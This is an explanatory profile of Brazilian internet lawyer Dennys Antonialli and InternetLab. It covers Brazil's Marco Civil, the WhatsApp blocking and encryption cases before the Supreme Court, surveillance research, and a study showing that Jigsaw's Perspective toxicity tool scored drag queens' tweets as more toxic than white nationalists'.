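# Dennys Antonialli on platform and AI regulation in Brazil

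## Who is Dennys Antonialli, and what is InternetLab?

Dennys Marcelo Antonialli is a Brazilian constitutional lawyer who works on privacy, state surveillance, freedom of expression and internet regulation. In 2014 he and two colleagues founded InternetLab, an independent research center on internet law and policy in São Paulo, and he was its executive director until at least June 2019. Brazil adopted its general internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, around the time InternetLab was founded, and much of his work concerns how that law should apply in practice. He has testified before Brazil's Congress and Supreme Court, and he co-wrote a study of how an AI moderation tool scored drag queens' tweets.

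### Education and career

Antonialli earned his first law degree from the University of São Paulo (USP) in 2008. He then earned a master's in law and business from Bucerius Law School and the WHU management school in Germany in 2010, and a master's in legal science from Stanford Law School in 2011. These dates come from *Dennys Marcelo Antonialli*, an entry in the online library of FAPESP, São Paulo state's research funding agency. He also worked on the technology and civil liberties team of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and advised a legal education project in Timor-Leste that Stanford ran with the Asia Foundation. The entry has no dates for either job.

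*Dennys Antonialli* (2019), a speaker page from RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, gives the fullest account of the next few years. In 2013 Antonialli was a research fellow at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. He attended the Oxford Internet Institute's summer doctoral program in July 2014 and returned to Stanford as a visiting scholar in 2016. At USP he was a founding member of the law school's Law, Internet and Society Nucleus, a teaching and research group that later supplied InternetLab with student collaborators.

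His doctorate in constitutional law at USP overlapped with his time as director of InternetLab. *Dennys Antonialli*, a short biography on the site of Necessary and Proportionate, a campaign for human rights limits on surveillance, lists him as both a doctoral candidate and the head of InternetLab. He also taught in USP's Department of Public Law in 2017 and 2018, and he had his doctorate by June 2019. None of these biographies lists a job in government or at a technology company, so up to 2019 he spoke on platform questions as an academic and the head of a nonprofit.

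### How InternetLab began

The other two founders were also lawyers with ties to USP. Mariana Valente had been a researcher at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro and legal coordinator of São Paulo's Museum of Modern Art, according to a profile from the University of St. Gallen, where she later taught. Francisco Brito Cruz had won a prize from Google and the Getulio Vargas Foundation for work on the Marco Civil while it was still a bill, according to his speaker page at WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers.

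The three USP researchers who set up InternetLab explained why they did so outside the university in a letter that opens its 2016–2017 yearbook (InternetLab, 2017). They wrote that USP's bureaucracy left them too little room to turn research into advocacy, which required more money and autonomy than the university allowed. They also worried that Brazil's inequalities and abuses of civil liberties would reappear in technology unless human rights advocates of many kinds took up the subject. In their view, Brazilian legal research relied on courtroom practice and textbooks, and few lawyers knew how the new technologies worked, which made policy debates dry.

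Antonialli signed that letter, so it is good evidence of what he thought InternetLab was for. The organization planned to advocate through research. It would gather facts about Brazil that nobody else had gathered, and use them to mediate between officials, companies, activists and scholars. The founders acknowledged that they first needed legitimacy. Academic credentials gave them access, they wrote, but keeping it would take research that people in the debate found relevant and impartial. By their own count, they took part in more than ten public hearings in Congress during the first three years.

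By 2017 the center had three directors and a staff of ten, including interns. Its research areas were privacy and surveillance, inequalities and identities, freedom of expression, and information and politics. Another team tracked new bills and rulings and published a free weekly newsletter.

### From court files to policy arguments

The clearest example of this method from Antonialli's time as director is InternetLab's work on app blocking. Brazilian judges had several times ordered entire services suspended, including WhatsApp. InternetLab's researchers collected the cases of apps and websites being blocked in Brazil and put the court proceedings on an interactive timeline, bloqueios.info. In June 2017, Antonialli spoke for InternetLab at a Supreme Court public hearing on the WhatsApp blocks and encryption. A lawyer who has the whole series of cases can discuss how judges use their power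 to block services, while the parties can usually discuss only their own dispute. The project continued after his directorship, and IRIS, another Brazilian internet research institute, lists InternetLab as a partner and funder of the project since 2022.

InternetLab's work on intimate images also reached Congress. In 2016 it published *O corpo é o código* ("The body is the code"), a book on the legal remedies open to people whose intimate pictures someone else has spread without consent. The researchers did long fieldwork with women's collectives in São Paulo and compared the legal strategies of dozens of countries. USP students then wrote a technical note on a pending bill, PL 5555/2013, and in December 2016 they and the InternetLab team discussed it with Tia Eron, the member of Congress in charge of reporting on the bill. The meeting shows that they had access to her, but it is not evidence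 that the text of the bill changed.

Other projects served a wider public. Antonialli's team wrote a column on internet rulings for the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, publishing more than 70 pieces in three years. It also built a library of court decisions on online speech at Dissenso.org, which held over 100 cases by October 2017. According to InternetLab (2023), the center drew on this library in 2021 for a submission to the Supreme Court arguing that the authorities were using the National Security Law to silence ordinary social media users. After Congress repealed the law, InternetLab argued that the justices should still rule on it because of what had been done to people while it was in force. Antonialli was no longer a director by then, so the submission illustrates the method he helped set up but should not be treated as his own statement.

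The founders also applied this approach to companies. In the 2017 yearbook, they argued that public policy on the internet includes more than government action, because private firms design the services and write their terms of use. In November 2016, InternetLab brought Facebook together with leaders of social movements to discuss the platform's rules on speech and violence. It also organized a closed meeting where company representatives and two US experts discussed investigators' requests for user data. Such access lets researchers learn about decisions that outsiders rarely see, but it also gives them a reason to protect their relationship with the companies.

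### Who pays for it

InternetLab is a nonprofit association that says it is neither a consultancy nor a law firm. Most of its money comes from foundations, and a smaller part comes from companies it studies. According to InternetLab's *2020 Annual Report* (2022), foundations and other nonprofits supplied 70.5 percent of its funding in 2020, companies 19.7 percent and development agencies 9.8 percent. In 2021, the companies' share fell to 10.33 percent, and the share from foundations and nonprofits rose to almost 85 percent.

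The Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and Google gave InternetLab general support in 2021, and Facebook paid for project work. WhatsApp was also a funder in 2020. InternetLab's current website lists Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders but still lists WhatsApp, which Meta owns, as a project funder in 2025.

In 2020 the directors wrote a funding policy that rules out money that requires party-political activity, or that a reasonable observer could see as favoring private interests over the public interest. The audit committee, whose members come from outside the association, takes part in checking large grants in advance. These rules are sensible, but InternetLab's own people apply them. A better sign of independence is what the center publishes about its funders' products. In 2020, when Google was a funder, InternetLab presented its researchers' test of Perspective,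 a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic readers are likely to find a text.

These figures probably all postdate Antonialli's directorship, so they are weak evidence of who funded InternetLab when he testified in 2017. WhatsApp's funding in 2020 does not show that it was a funder at the time of that hearing.

### Departure from InternetLab

No announcement gives the date on which Antonialli stepped down, but the documents best fit a departure in the second half of 2019 or very early in 2020. RightsCon listed him as executive director in June 2019. On 3 February 2020, Valente signed *Carta de Manifestação de Interesse* (Valente, 2020), a letter registering InternetLab for the elections to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, as the association's legal representative. Her signature is weak evidence that he had left, because she had been a director from the start. The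 2020 annual report is stronger evidence. It lists only Brito Cruz and Valente on the board, and Antonialli isn't named among the staff, the advisory board or the audit committee. The staff list includes two successive heads for some research areas, so it would probably have included anyone who had worked there for part of 2020.

He seems to have given up his formal membership as well. In 2021 InternetLab enlarged its general assembly, which elects the directors, and named Brito Cruz and Valente as the only previous members. Three outsiders joined them: the communications policy consultant João Brant, Silvana Bahia of the technology nonprofit Olabi, and the law professor Laura Schertel. Brito Cruz became executive director in the same reform and still held that title when he published *Inteligência artificial e internet* (2024), an article on AI in content moderation. Fernanda Campagnucci,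 who ran Open Knowledge Brazil until 2024, has since taken over, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Fernanda Campagnucci*.

It is unclear what Antonialli did next. None of the biographies or InternetLab documents names a later employer or a reason for leaving. The 2021 journal version of the drag queen study lists only USP as his affiliation, and FAPESP's entry still has an old biography that describes the Berlin fellowship as current. This gap matters more than it would for most scholars because people who know platform law often move between universities, nonprofits, law firms and platforms, and a reader would weigh a view on liability differently if it came from a company's employee. There is no evidence either way on whether Antonialli made such a move. InternetLab's positions from 2020 onward belong to his former colleagues unless he signed them.

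### The Marco Civil and Article 19

The Marco Civil, Law 12.965 of 2014, is Brazil's general law on internet rights and duties. It is an ordinary statute that Congress can amend like any other, though people often call it an internet bill of rights. The Ministry of Justice drafted it through a public consultation that ran online for years and drew comments from academics and many civil society groups. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025), a chapter in a book on platform regulation, recounts how telecommunications companies, broadcasters, copyright holders and law enforcement officials fought it. The bill gained momentum in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed that US agencies had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. Because so many groups helped shape the law, it gained more political standing than its legal rank gave it, and proposals to amend it tended to cause alarm.

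Its most disputed provision is Article 19, on intermediary liability, which sets out when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post. If a user posts something defamatory, the person it targets can complain to the platform, which may remove the post under its own rules or leave it up. Under the original Article 19, the platform is not liable for leaving it up at that stage. The target has to go to court and persuade a judge that the post is unlawful. If the judge agrees, the order must identify the material clearly and specifically, which the Superior Court of Justice has interpreted as requiring the exact web address. The platform becomes liable for the damage only if it then fails to remove the post, within the technical limits of its service.

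An early version of the bill used notice and takedown, in which a platform risks liability if it fails to act on a complaint. Some Brazilian courts had applied even stricter liability. During the second round of consultation, the drafters replaced notice and takedown with the court order rule. They reasoned that a platform that is liable for wrongly keeping a post, but not for wrongly deleting one, will delete whatever anyone complains about. Under the court order rule, a judge decides what is unlawful. The drawback is that people with a good complaint must sue and wait while the post stays online.

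The drafters made an exception for intimate images published without consent, because they thought requiring a court order would do too much harm. Under Article 21, a platform that receives a valid notice from the victim, or from someone the victim has authorized, must act diligently to remove the images or be liable for the harm. Copyright is the other exception. Rights holders had lobbied so hard that the bill was stuck, so its sponsors agreed to leave the subject to a copyright reform that never happened. Courts have since leaned toward notice and takedown for copyright too.

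Article 19 of the Marco Civil deals with the posts a platform leaves up. The law has almost nothing on content moderation, meaning a platform's own decisions to remove, hide, rank or keep what users post. Most lawyers take this to mean that companies may enforce their own rules and are not punished for waiting for a court order before removing a post. But the law gives no clear procedure to a user whose lawful post disappears, and the Brazilian scholar Clara Keller has objected that most disputes over online content never reach a court. Article 19 remained in force throughout Antonialli's time at InternetLab, although a constitutional challenge to it was pending at the Supreme Court from 2017.

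## What has Antonialli argued about encryption, surveillance and personal data?

Antonialli's most detailed statement on encryption is a brief that he and two InternetLab colleagues sent to the Supreme Court in May 2017, after Brazilian judges had ordered four nationwide suspensions of WhatsApp. They accepted that a judge may sometimes block an app, but argued that a judge may not do so to punish a company for failing to hand over its users' data. His research on surveillance examines what police may collect and when they need a judge's permission.

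### From a court order to a nationwide block

The case that led to the May 2016 block began in Lagarto, a small town in the northeastern state of Sergipe. The Federal Police were investigating a drug trafficking group and wanted to read the suspects' WhatsApp messages as they were sent. The judge, Marcel Maia Montalvão, ordered the interception, but the police received no messages. In March 2016 he ordered the arrest of Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America. An appeals court freed Dzodan after a day.

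The judge then ordered the phone companies to block WhatsApp for 72 hours or pay 500,000 reais a day, and the service went down at 2 p.m. on 2 May, as The Intercept reported. OONI (2016), a project that measures internet censorship, tested access to WhatsApp's website but not the app. It found that two providers, Tim and Oi, had kept their customers from reaching the site by tampering with the system that translates web addresses into server addresses.

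WhatsApp argued that it had nothing to hand over. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. WhatsApp also deletes messages from its servers after delivery.

The original dispute, however, was over jurisdiction rather than encryption. WhatsApp announced in April 2016, after the first two suspension orders, that it had put end-to-end encryption in place. WhatsApp had no office in Brazil, so judges sent their orders to Facebook's Brazilian subsidiary, which replied that it was a separate company with no control over the messaging service. US law also barred American providers from disclosing the content of messages without a US warrant. Brazilian judges answered that a company serving Brazilians must obey Brazilian courts.

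| Order | Court | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Teresina, Piauí | Appeals court lifted it; probably never took effect |
| December 2015 (48 hours) | São Bernardo do Campo, São Paulo | Appeals court lifted it after hours of outage |
| May 2016 (72 hours) | Lagarto, Sergipe | Appeals court lifted it after about a day |
| July 2016 | Duque de Caxias, Rio de Janeiro | Supreme Court suspended it the same day |

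Some sources count three cases and others four because there were four orders, but reports of WhatsApp going down begin with December 2015. In the July case, the judge had explicitly asked the company to disable encryption for the people under investigation, according to *Brazil* (2016), a statement from the free expression organization Article 19.

Judges relied mainly on Articles 10 to 12 of the Marco Civil. Article 10 lets companies disclose private messages only under a court order. Article 11 requires companies that handle the data of people in Brazil to respect Brazilian law, including the rights to privacy and to secret communications. The penalties in Article 12 for breaking either article are a warning, a fine, a temporary suspension of certain data-handling activities, or a ban on them. On a broad reading, a company that ignores a court order has broken Brazilian law and can be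 suspended. On a narrow reading, the penalties apply only to companies that violate users' privacy or mishandle their data, and WhatsApp had done neither.

The higher courts mostly avoided that question and lifted the orders because cutting off millions of people was disproportionate. In the last two cases, they added that the blocks seemed hard to reconcile with the Marco Civil, but did not decide whether WhatsApp had to provide the messages.

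### What Antonialli told the Supreme Court

Two political parties took the matter to the Supreme Court. In ADPF 403, the Popular Socialist Party asked the justices to stop judges from suspending WhatsApp, arguing that the suspensions violated freedom of communication. In ADI 5527, the Party of the Republic challenged the Article 12 penalties. The court held a joint hearing in June 2017, and its scheduling order, Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403* (2017), gave Antonialli 20 minutes on the first afternoon. IRIS's *Public Hearing on WhatsApp blocks* (2017) lists InternetLab among the speakers who defended encryption but does not quote him. The better guide to his position is therefore InternetLab's written brief, *Contribuição por escrito* (2017), which he signed with Francisco Brito Cruz and Jacqueline de Souza Abreu, then InternetLab's research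 coordinator.

The brief drew on the cases collected at bloqueios.info. It separated orders that punished a company for disobeying a judge from orders that targeted a service as illegal. The first group had seven orders, against YouTube, Facebook and WhatsApp, and higher courts had overturned all of them. The second included orders against Uber, the anonymous messaging app Secret and several film piracy sites. Higher courts reversed the orders against Uber and Secret after finding nothing illegal in the services.

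Antonialli and his colleagues then asked whether the service itself is mainly illegal, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the block serves a legitimate purpose. Under these tests, a site devoted to child sexual abuse images can be blocked despite any user's claim to keep it open, because only a complete block stops the harm. WhatsApp, however, is a lawful service, and judges had milder ways to press it, such as daily fines or a request through Brazil's legal assistance treaty with the United States. They therefore argued that blocking WhatsApp as a punishment was unconstitutional.

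InternetLab's position was narrower than WhatsApp's. WhatsApp told the court that the Marco Civil prohibited orders blocking apps, whereas InternetLab's team opposed a general ban on blocking and set out both readings of Article 12 without choosing one. The team also pointed out that judges might find authority for a block in their general power to order precautionary measures.

They took a firmer line on encryption itself, writing that no Brazilian law prohibited it or required app makers to build their services so that police could intercept messages. Phone companies did have that duty under the telecommunications regulator's rules. They also warned against a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets the authorities read messages. They argued that nobody knew how to build one that only police with a court order could use, so criminals would eventually exploit it too and every user would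 be less safe.

They proposed that investigators use other evidence. WhatsApp could still provide account details and metadata, which show who contacted whom, when, and sometimes roughly where. Police could seize phones, ask Apple for backups, question witnesses or send undercover agents into chat groups, as the Federal Police had done on Telegram and WhatsApp where suspects were discussing terrorist attacks.

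Antonialli and his co-signers conceded that treaty requests could take years and no longer met investigators' legitimate needs. They wanted Brazil to help negotiate a better system, but judges with live cases in 2016 did not yet have one. The delays weaken their claim that effective alternatives were available, because it depends partly on the treaty working well, but they do not affect the argument that a block is too harsh.

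A few months earlier, in March 2017, Antonialli and Beatriz Kira, a lead researcher at InternetLab, had discussed some of these questions in an interview with Amie Stepanovich, US policy manager at the digital rights group Access Now. According to InternetLab's *Encryption, Hacking, and App Blocking*, they asked her what encryption is for, whether anyone can get around it, when police should have access to metadata, and what to make of government hacking. The questions show what interested Antonialli, but they are not evidence that he agreed with Stepanovich's answers.

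### The investigators' case

The police also had a serious argument. Edson Fachin, the justice in charge of the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403* (ADPF 403), presents it at length in his vote, quoting the Lagarto judge and the Federal Police. Brazilian law already lets a judge authorize a wiretap on a suspect's phone calls and text messages, and the police wanted the same for WhatsApp. They said they had never asked for old messages, only for a live copy of what the suspects were sending, and that the investigation had stalled without it.

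The alternatives do not fully meet that request. Metadata can show that two suspects talk every night, but not what they are planning. A seized phone may contain the conversation, but seizing it alerts the suspect to the investigation.

The police also disputed that interception was impossible. They argued that WhatsApp Web already displayed a user's conversations on a second screen, and that the company could change software it had written. BlackBerry, another company known for its security, had given them messages in real time. Montalvão added that no fundamental right is absolute and accused Facebook of using privacy to protect its share price. He acknowledged that a block would also cut off the messages the police wanted to read, but its purpose was to force the company to comply.

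At the hearing, prosecutors, the judges' association and the bar association's federal council also argued for access. Some speakers on this side suggested a backdoor, and others intercepting messages as they passed through WhatsApp's servers. The judges' association (AMB, 2018) objected that a general ban on blocks would stop judges from weighing the facts of each case. Federal prosecutors later made a similar point against a Senate bill to restrict blocking, arguing in *Suspensão do funcionamento ou do bloqueio de acesso a aplicações de internet* (Ministério Público Federal) that lawmakers cannot foresee every case and that suspension may sometimes be the only adequate measure.

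The two sides partly meant different things by "impossible". WhatsApp could not read the messages with its existing system, but the technical experts at the hearing accepted that the system could be changed to turn off encryption for particular users, though they considered this costly and unwise. They said suspects could detect some forms of interception and move to another app.

Pereira, Rodrigues and Vieira (2021), in *Percepções sobre criptografia e investigações criminais no Brasil*, examined a related proposal, in which the company secretly adds the police to a conversation. They concluded that this weakens encryption even if the underlying mathematics stays the same, because it requires interfering with how the app distributes encryption keys. Their conclusion seems right and answers the WhatsApp Web argument well, but it doesn't settle the real disagreement, which is about how much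 security a society should give up to catch traffickers.

### Where the Supreme Court cases stand

By August 2021, Fachin and Rosa Weber, the justice in charge of ADI 5527, had both voted, but the court had not finished either case, so their votes alone do not establish its decision. No final ruling since then is known, though one or both cases may have closed by late 2026.

Fachin voted to rule out any reading of the Marco Civil that would let a judge demand access to end-to-end encrypted messages or otherwise weaken an app's encryption. This would go further than InternetLab's main argument, which was about blocking as a punishment. According to Pereira and colleagues, both justices also accepted the narrow reading of Article 12. Fachin thanked the hearing's participants and listed an essay by Abreu among his sources. His summary of those sources does not include Antonialli, so it would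 be hard to show that the brief changed his mind.

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for questions of federal law, has gone further in practice, holding in two cases that judges may not penalize a provider for failing to carry out an interception that encryption makes technically impossible. These rulings help WhatsApp, but they do not settle whether a law could constitutionally require the company to redesign its service.

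The Supreme Court is still deciding how easily police should get other data. In August 2026 it suspended a separate case on whether investigators need a court order for IP data, which can help link online activity to an internet connection. Justice Cristiano Zanin had voted to require one except in extremely urgent cases where a life is at risk, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF suspende julgamento sobre acesso a dados de IP sem ordem judicial* (2026). The case matters for Antonialli's argument because the alternatives to reading messages depend heavily on such data.

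### State surveillance and searches of phones

Antonialli had been studying those other powers since before the encryption dispute. He and Abreu wrote a report on Brazilian surveillance law for a project that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, ran in eight Latin American countries. The report came out in Portuguese in September 2015 and in English that December, as *State Surveillance of Communications in Brazil and the Protection of Fundamental Rights* (Antonialli and Abreu, 2015). It analyses the laws and regulations on police and national security surveillance, but does not show how many people the state was watching.

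Their main finding was that Brazil's legal principles looked protective, but the authorities widely circumvented them in practice. One problem was the variety of data retention rules, which make companies store records about all their customers in case investigators later need them. Most of these rules came from the telecommunications regulator, and one required internet providers to keep connection logs for a year. Both points are in the summary on the Necessary and Proportionate website.

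This report is in some tension with the 2017 brief. The report treats stored data about everyone as a threat to privacy, while the brief cites metadata as part of the reason police can manage without reading messages. The positions are compatible if a judge must approve access in each case, and the brief did specify individual authorization. But a judge's approval only controls who sees the records, and companies still have to keep them.

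In their post *"Necessary and Proportionate" platform releases results of InternetLab/EFF surveillance report*, Antonialli and Abreu also warned that two bills then before Congress, PL 215/15 and PL 3237/15, would make it easier for the authorities to obtain user data. They recommended comparing the laws of other countries in the region and favored models that promote transparency and privacy. A second edition of the report, *Vigilância sobre as comunicações no Brasil* (Abreu and Antonialli, 2017), dealt with interception, access to confidential records, infiltration and the constitutional limits on each.

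His later work moved from communications networks to police searches of phones. Police who arrest someone in the act of committing a crime may search the person's body and clothes without a warrant. Antonialli, Abreu, Heloisa Massaro and Maria Luciano examined whether this power extends to the contents of a phone found in the search, which may include years of messages, photographs and location records. Their study, *Acesso de autoridades policiais a celulares em abordagens e flagrantes* (2019), covered how state courts had ruled on police access to phones during stops and arrests.

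Studying state courts makes sense because most ordinary criminal cases begin there. But their rulings give an incomplete picture of police behavior, since an unchallenged search may not appear in them. Antonialli and Abreu also wrote about phones in a chapter of InternetLab's *Direitos Fundamentais e Processo Penal na era digital* (2020). Its title compares the phone to a treasure chest and describes how surveillance in Brazil has expanded as phones have become more advanced and more common.

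This research qualifies the advice in the WhatsApp brief, because seizing a phone leaves other users' encryption intact but can expose far more of one person's life than a wiretap would.

### Personal data and automated decisions

In July 2015 a judge ordered a block on Tudo sobre Todos ("Everything about everyone"), a website that published personal data. In the brief, Antonialli and his co-signers argued that such blocks are constitutional when a site spreads illegally collected data. They accepted the protection of personal data as a good enough reason to restrict communication, but not a company's failure to obey a data request.

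Brazil had no general data protection law until 2018, when Congress approved the LGPD, Law 13.709, in July and President Michel Temer signed it in August. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that a computer makes using their personal data, with no human involved, if those decisions affect their interests. Examples include decisions based on a credit score or consumer profile. If asked, the company must also explain the criteria and procedures it used. It may withhold trade secrets, but the national data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination.

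Suppose a bank's software refuses Ana a loan because its records show an unpaid debt. She asks for a review and an explanation, and learns that the debt belongs to someone with a similar name. The bank corrects the record, runs the software again and approves the loan. But if the records are accurate and the software gives too much weight to her neighborhood, running it again will produce the same refusal. A bank employee might notice that Ana has a steady income and has never missed a payment, but the LGPD does not require the bank to have a person review the decision.

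The original law gave people the right to a review by a human being. In December 2018, a provisional measure removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, leaving the data protection authority to set the details according to a company's size and the amount of data it handles. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that provision in July 2019. His stated reasons were that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

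The cost objection is somewhat persuasive for a lender that makes thousands of small decisions a day. But only people who ask for a review would need one, and the vetoed text already allowed lighter rules for small companies. Without a human reviewer, Article 20 is useful for correcting bad data but much less useful for challenging a bad model. The AI bill would give more rights to people affected by AI systems.

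The brief and both editions of the surveillance report do not place Antonialli on either side of this dispute. They came out before the LGPD, and an argument for judges to supervise the police does not imply a position on whether a bank should have to employ human reviewers.

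## What did the study of drag queens and AI moderation find?

In 2019 Antonialli and two InternetLab colleagues tested how Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool, scored the tweets of well-known American drag queens. Many of the queens' accounts had higher average toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. The results are good evidence that the tool wrongly scored queer speech as toxic. They don't show that any platform removed it, although some later writers describe drag queens' posts as censored or flagged.

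Antonialli's co-authors were Alessandra Gomes of InternetLab and Thiago Dias Oliva, whom the Decoding Hate podcast episode *Not Bias, Not For Us?* introduces as InternetLab's former head of research. The first results came out in 2019, and WIRED covered them that year. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes published the full article, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, in the journal *Sexuality & Culture* in 2021. Companies were developing AI to find toxic posts, and the three worried that a tool that couldn't recognize friendly uses of rude words could hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

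### How Perspective scores a text

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, which the InternetLab team wrote as a percentage. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 research papers that used or examined the tool in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

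Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The model learned which wording tended to go with which label and applies those patterns to new text. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelers followed a looser rule, under which a comment could count as toxic just for being rude. Jigsaw did not document who the labelers were, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them knew how drag queens talk.

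A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to perceive a text as toxic. A score of 80 percent doesn't mean that a tweet is twice as nasty as one at 40 percent, or that 80 in 100 readers objected to it. Jigsaw set the scale using a collection of comments in which half were toxic, a far higher share than on any ordinary website, so an average of 30 percent doesn't mean that three in ten of an account's tweets were abusive.

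Perspective also scores only the text of a comment, without information about who wrote it, who received it or what came before. It therefore gives the same words the same score whether they come from a friend or a stalker.

### Mock impoliteness

That is a serious problem with drag queens, who often insult each other for fun. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, meaning rude language that isn't offensive in context. One form is "reading", which *Haute couture?* (2023), an article on drag queens' speech, describes as witty and often cutthroat mock insults. Reading contests are a regular feature of *RuPaul's Drag Race*, the American reality show from which the InternetLab team chose its drag queens.

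The insults also help drag queens build a thick skin, according to earlier research on their backstage talk that Dias Oliva and colleagues cite. People who expect abuse from strangers get used to it among friends, who make the words less hurtful.

One of the study's examples is a tweet by Darienne Lake, a former contestant on the show: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) reproduces it as an example of mock impoliteness. Almost any reader can see that Lake is congratulating someone. In a model trained on thousands of hostile comments containing "bitch", the word strongly raises the tweet's toxicity score, and only the rest of the sentence can lower it.

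The researchers compared tweets like this with racist tweets from white supremacists that got low scores. A white nationalist could get a low score by writing, for example, that every people deserves a homeland and that newcomers should return to theirs. This hypothetical tweet calls for expelling people because of their origin, but its tone is calm and it contains no swear words or slurs. If Perspective scores it below Lake's tweet, the tool has ranked the two by vocabulary, and a moderator who trusts the ranking will wrongly review Lake's tweet first.

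### The test and its results

The team collected more than 114,000 English-language tweets from *Drag Race* contestants, far-right figures and other public figures, ran them through Perspective, and averaged the scores for each account. The drag queens' averages ranged from 16.68 to 37.81 percent, and the white nationalists' from 21.30 to 28.87 percent.

The researchers also scored single words for toxicity. "Gay" on its own scored 76.10 percent, far above the average of any drag queen in the study, probably because people often used the word as an insult in the comments Perspective was trained on.

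To see how the scores might affect what a reader sees, the team looked at Tune, a browser plug-in from Jigsaw that used Perspective to hide comments above a toxicity level the reader chose. By the team's count, Tune would have hidden 3,925 of the drag queens' tweets and left the great majority visible. WIRED reported this as 3.7 percent of all the tweets analyzed, but 3,925 is about 3.4 percent of 114,000. The 3.7 percent figure would fit a total of about 106,000, which may be the number of tweets by drag queens alone.

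Finally, the team read tweets to see where Perspective went wrong. They concluded that it did not account for social context and missed cases where a conventionally offensive word meant something else in LGBTQ speech.

### How far the results go

The account averages have attracted the most attention, but they are the weakest part of the study. The two groups' ranges overlap, and the lowest average in either group belongs to a drag queen. The study also compared many drag queens with only a few white nationalists. Even if both groups had the same spread of averages, the larger group would probably contain both the highest and the lowest. So the ranges don't show that drag queens as a group scored worse than white nationalists.

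The results do show that Perspective could not tell the groups apart, which is enough to support the researchers' main point. If a company had ranked accounts by toxicity to find extremists, many drag queens would have ranked ahead of them.

A defender of Perspective could reply that it estimates whether readers will find a text rude, and that Jigsaw never built it to find extremists. Many readers do find "bitch" rude. On this view, Lake's high score and a polite racist's low score are both correct. Hartmann and colleagues similarly complain that too many papers measure hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, with scores for toxicity, which covers rude language of all kinds.

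This is a fair defense of the tool, but it doesn't help a platform that uses it to moderate. Dias Oliva and colleagues were writing about companies that use toxicity scores to decide what people see. They argue that a system that ignores the friendly function of mock insults can reinforce bias, whatever its designers intended. Díaz and colleagues, who worked at Google and its sister company DeepMind, went further and questioned the definition of toxicity. They argued that people who face insults every day may stay in a conversation that hurts them, so a measure based on who leaves can miss the harm.

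The defense also doesn't explain the score for "gay", which isn't a rude word. A one-word test is artificial, since few people tweet a single word and those who do may mean it as a taunt. But in an evaluation published in 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers had found the same fault in complete sentences such as "I am a gay man", which scored as toxic. Together, the two results are the best evidence that Perspective penalized queer people for stating their identity as well as for swearing.

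The sample limits how widely the findings apply. *Drag Race* contestants are entertainers whose public image depends partly on insults, and most LGBTQ people don't write like them. The tweets were also all in English, although the researchers were Brazilian. Perspective's scores varied a great deal by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite one test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A Brazilian regulator therefore can't learn from the study how the tool treated drag queens who post in Portuguese.

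### From scores to "censorship"

The 3,925 tweets are ones that a plug-in would have hidden only from readers who chose to install it, so the study did not measure removals. Hartmann and colleagues also do not name Twitter among the users of Perspective.

Platforms also ban people for reasons that have little to do with the tone of a tweet, so a low toxicity score doesn't protect an extremist if the company considers other factors. Dias Oliva and colleagues' article cites 2020 news reports that YouTube had banned the white nationalists David Duke, Richard Spencer and Stefan Molyneux, and that Twitter had permanently banned Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

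Later accounts often skip this distinction. An article on OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, lists "censoring drag queens' 'mock impoliteness'", a phrase that seems to come from the study, among instances of harmful social media censorship. *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), a news article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, says that drag queens' content is disproportionately "flagged as hate speech". The headline of a Leiden University interview, *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020), presents lower exposure as a fact. Platforms may well have treated drag queens this way, but showing it would require records of what they removed or hid. The word "silencing" in the study's title probably encouraged the stronger reading, although the title ends in a question mark and the subtitle refers to "risks".

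### Jigsaw's response and the problem of context

Jigsaw was open about the general problem. It published the "I am a gay man" result and ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. According to Jigsaw's *Research*, a page on Perspective's website, the data came from about two million comments on the Civil Comments platform. Hartmann and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the company, call this openness rare among commercial providers. Neither step responded specifically to the drag queen study, and better training on sentences such as "I am a gay man" would not teach a model to recognize when "bitch" is affectionate.

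Díaz and colleagues took up that harder problem and used the study as a central example. They agreed that drag queens' insults can be good for the people who exchange them, and looked for ways a classifier could take this into account. One way is to give labelers more context. In an earlier experiment, labelers who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were less likely to call it toxic. Another way is to hire labelers who know the community. A system could also use an author's past posts to interpret a new one.

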